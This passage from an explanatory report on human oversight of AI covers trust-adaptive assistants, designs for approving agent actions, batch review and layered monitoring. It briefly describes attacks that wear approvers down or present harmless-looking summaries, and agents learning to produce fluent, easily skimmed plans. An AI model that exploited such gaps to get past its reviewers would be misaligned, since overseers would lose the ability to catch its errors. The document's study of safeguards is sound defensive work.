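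Trust predicted whether people then accepted the AI's advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason call this a cognitive bias, but a person who calculated from a higher estimate of the AI's accuracy would show the same pattern, because anyone who accepts more advice will usually accept more of both correct and incorrect advice.

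The researchers then compared people whose assistant adapted to their trust with people whose assistant didn't. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors, and the researchers counted only cases where the person had initially disagreed with the AI. They tried the pauses and the "thinking" message only on lay people.

| What the assistant did | When it did so | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
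| Explained why its answer might be right | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%, and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Gave reasons why its answer might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Made people wait ten seconds before choosing | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose |
| Showed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before answering | Trust below 5 | Little or no benefit |

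The results were similar with a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When trust was low, adapting reduced the share of correct advice that people rejected from 65.1% to 44.4%. When trust was high, it reduced the share of wrong advice that they accepted from 56.4% to 42.4%.

Showing the explanations every time was less effective. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations were less accurate than doctors who saw none. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse if they always saw reasons against its answer than if they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine such reasons less closely when they always appear. These results are the best evidence here that a safeguard can fail by becoming routine, though the groups were small. The explanations may not account for all of the benefit, because people who saw a supporting explanation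 also had to wait 15 seconds before choosing.

The design responds to the level of trust, whatever its source. It could therefore help with habitual, institutional or relational trust, provided users report their trust honestly. It could also discourage well-founded trust. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with the user. Cutting over-reliance by 14 percentage points, as in the language-model experiment, would prevent 1.4 mistakes across the 10 cases where the AI is wrong. That benefit would disappear if the same warning made people reject 1.6 percentage points more of the 90 correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

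In practice, the assistant would also need an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of each session. The best estimates correlated with users' reported trust at only 0.51, and none of the methods detected very high or very low trust well. Asking users after every decision would work only until they began giving the same number each time. A vendor could also misuse the answers by reassuring users whenever their trust fell, whether or not the product was trustworthy. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

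### Proposals for overseeing agents

Most of these experiments involved one answer at a time, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose both skill and attention, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents will produce more such plans, and people will examine them even less.

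Their paper makes a case for designs and doesn't test any. The evidence for five current proposals varies a good deal:

| Design | Trust it addresses | Evidence | Main cost | How it could become routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger approvals | Habitual | Indirect: Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands | One mistaken approval lets more through | People approve the summary without reading the details |
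| The expert's view before the agent's | Habitual, including deference that people don't notice | Tested on single answers, with mixed results | Time, and the expert must be able to form a view | People enter a placeholder to get to the agent's answer |
| The best case for each option | Relational, when people rely on one persuasive adviser | Partly tested, in debates and with reasons against the AI's answer | More reading, and weak options may look respectable | People skip to the option the agent prefers |
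| Independent information | Institutional, and relational trust in the agent's own account | Indirect: Allegheny County staff used case files to catch faulty scores | Someone must collect and maintain it | Nobody opens it |
| Practice without AI | Habitual, when people have stopped doing the work themselves | Studies of lost skill, which don't show that practice prevents it | Slower work | People practise only on easy cases |

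Agent platforms are already moving towards fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. It also describes an Amazon service that can hand an action back to the user to change or add information, instead of only asking for a yes or no. Neither example shows whether these designs help people catch more errors.

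When reviewers approve commands in batches, a larger share of their decisions involve a dangerous command. If one command in 100 is dangerous, about 18% of batches of 20 will contain at least one. But the reviewer still has to find it among the other 19, and an attacker can exploit the summary that makes the batch readable. The Singapore Consensus mentions work by Google DeepMind on attacks that wear approvers down or present harmless-looking summaries. In the version Mitchell and colleagues describe, people review a batch after the agent has finished it, so any irreversible action needs its own approval first.

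Visual search research suggests another way to phrase the request. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, and the prevalence effect disappeared. A reviewer could similarly have to pick the most worrying command in each batch, which nobody can do by pressing "approve" automatically. But the reviewer would still have to decide whether to let the command run, and the effect returned when other researchers added a second question asking whether the chosen item really was a target.

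Asking for the expert's view first might not have been enough at Greenfields, where even analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. Recording that first view would at least let the analyst, or a later reviewer, see that the agent had changed the analyst's mind.

Showing the case for each option could help against one-sided persuasion, much as debate helped the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent pause before a consequential step and let the user choose between alternatives. This may work less well if the agent writes the case for each alternative, because it can still favour one by arguing the other badly.

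Independent information matters because an agent's account of its work may contain the same mistakes as the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Mitchell's team suggests comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. Claude Code's classifier applies a similar principle by ignoring the agent's explanations. A human approver can't read every log, so the most useful information will often be one relevant fact from another source, such as the supplier's bank details from before the agent touched the file.

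Practice may be the easiest of the five to combine with another safeguard. If a clerk processes one invoice in 20 without seeing the AI's answer, the clerk stays in practice, and the firm can compare the two answers as an independent check on both the clerk and the AI. But practice maintains skill rather than attention, so the clerk can still approve the other 19 invoices without reading them.

None of these five designs helps much when an overseer has calculated that checking isn't worth her while. To address this, Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that reward quick approval, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. These changes would help the loan officer more than another on-screen warning.

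### Spreading oversight across several people

Even a well-designed approval screen depends on one person at one moment. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone checks and corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people such as developers look for patterns across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, officials enforce laws and contracts. The paper's standard for oversight is whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having someone in the role isn't enough.

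Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, as in baggage screening. They ask whether overseers can get the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and then whether they can act on it. A clerk who correctly suspects a payment but can't stop it fails only the last test, and a better explanation of the AI's answer wouldn't help.

The systemic layer needs much less attention from each clerk. Suppose a separate team opens 50 randomly chosen invoices a week. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the team should find two or three errors a week, or about ten if its accuracy falls to 80%. An alarm set at seven errors would go off in about nine weeks out of ten after the decline, and falsely in only about one week in 85 before it. The checks would take 500 minutes a week. They would reveal a decline that clerks looking at one invoice at a time might miss, though they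 wouldn't stop the first wrong payment.

This design gives clerks a better reason for institutional trust. It can also make that trust excessive if the clerks and the team each rely on the other's checks. Laux's "institutionalised distrust" carries the same risk.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. These exercises tested whether people could use the template, not whether it helped overseers catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents work together, and that such systems may need limits built in before deployment.
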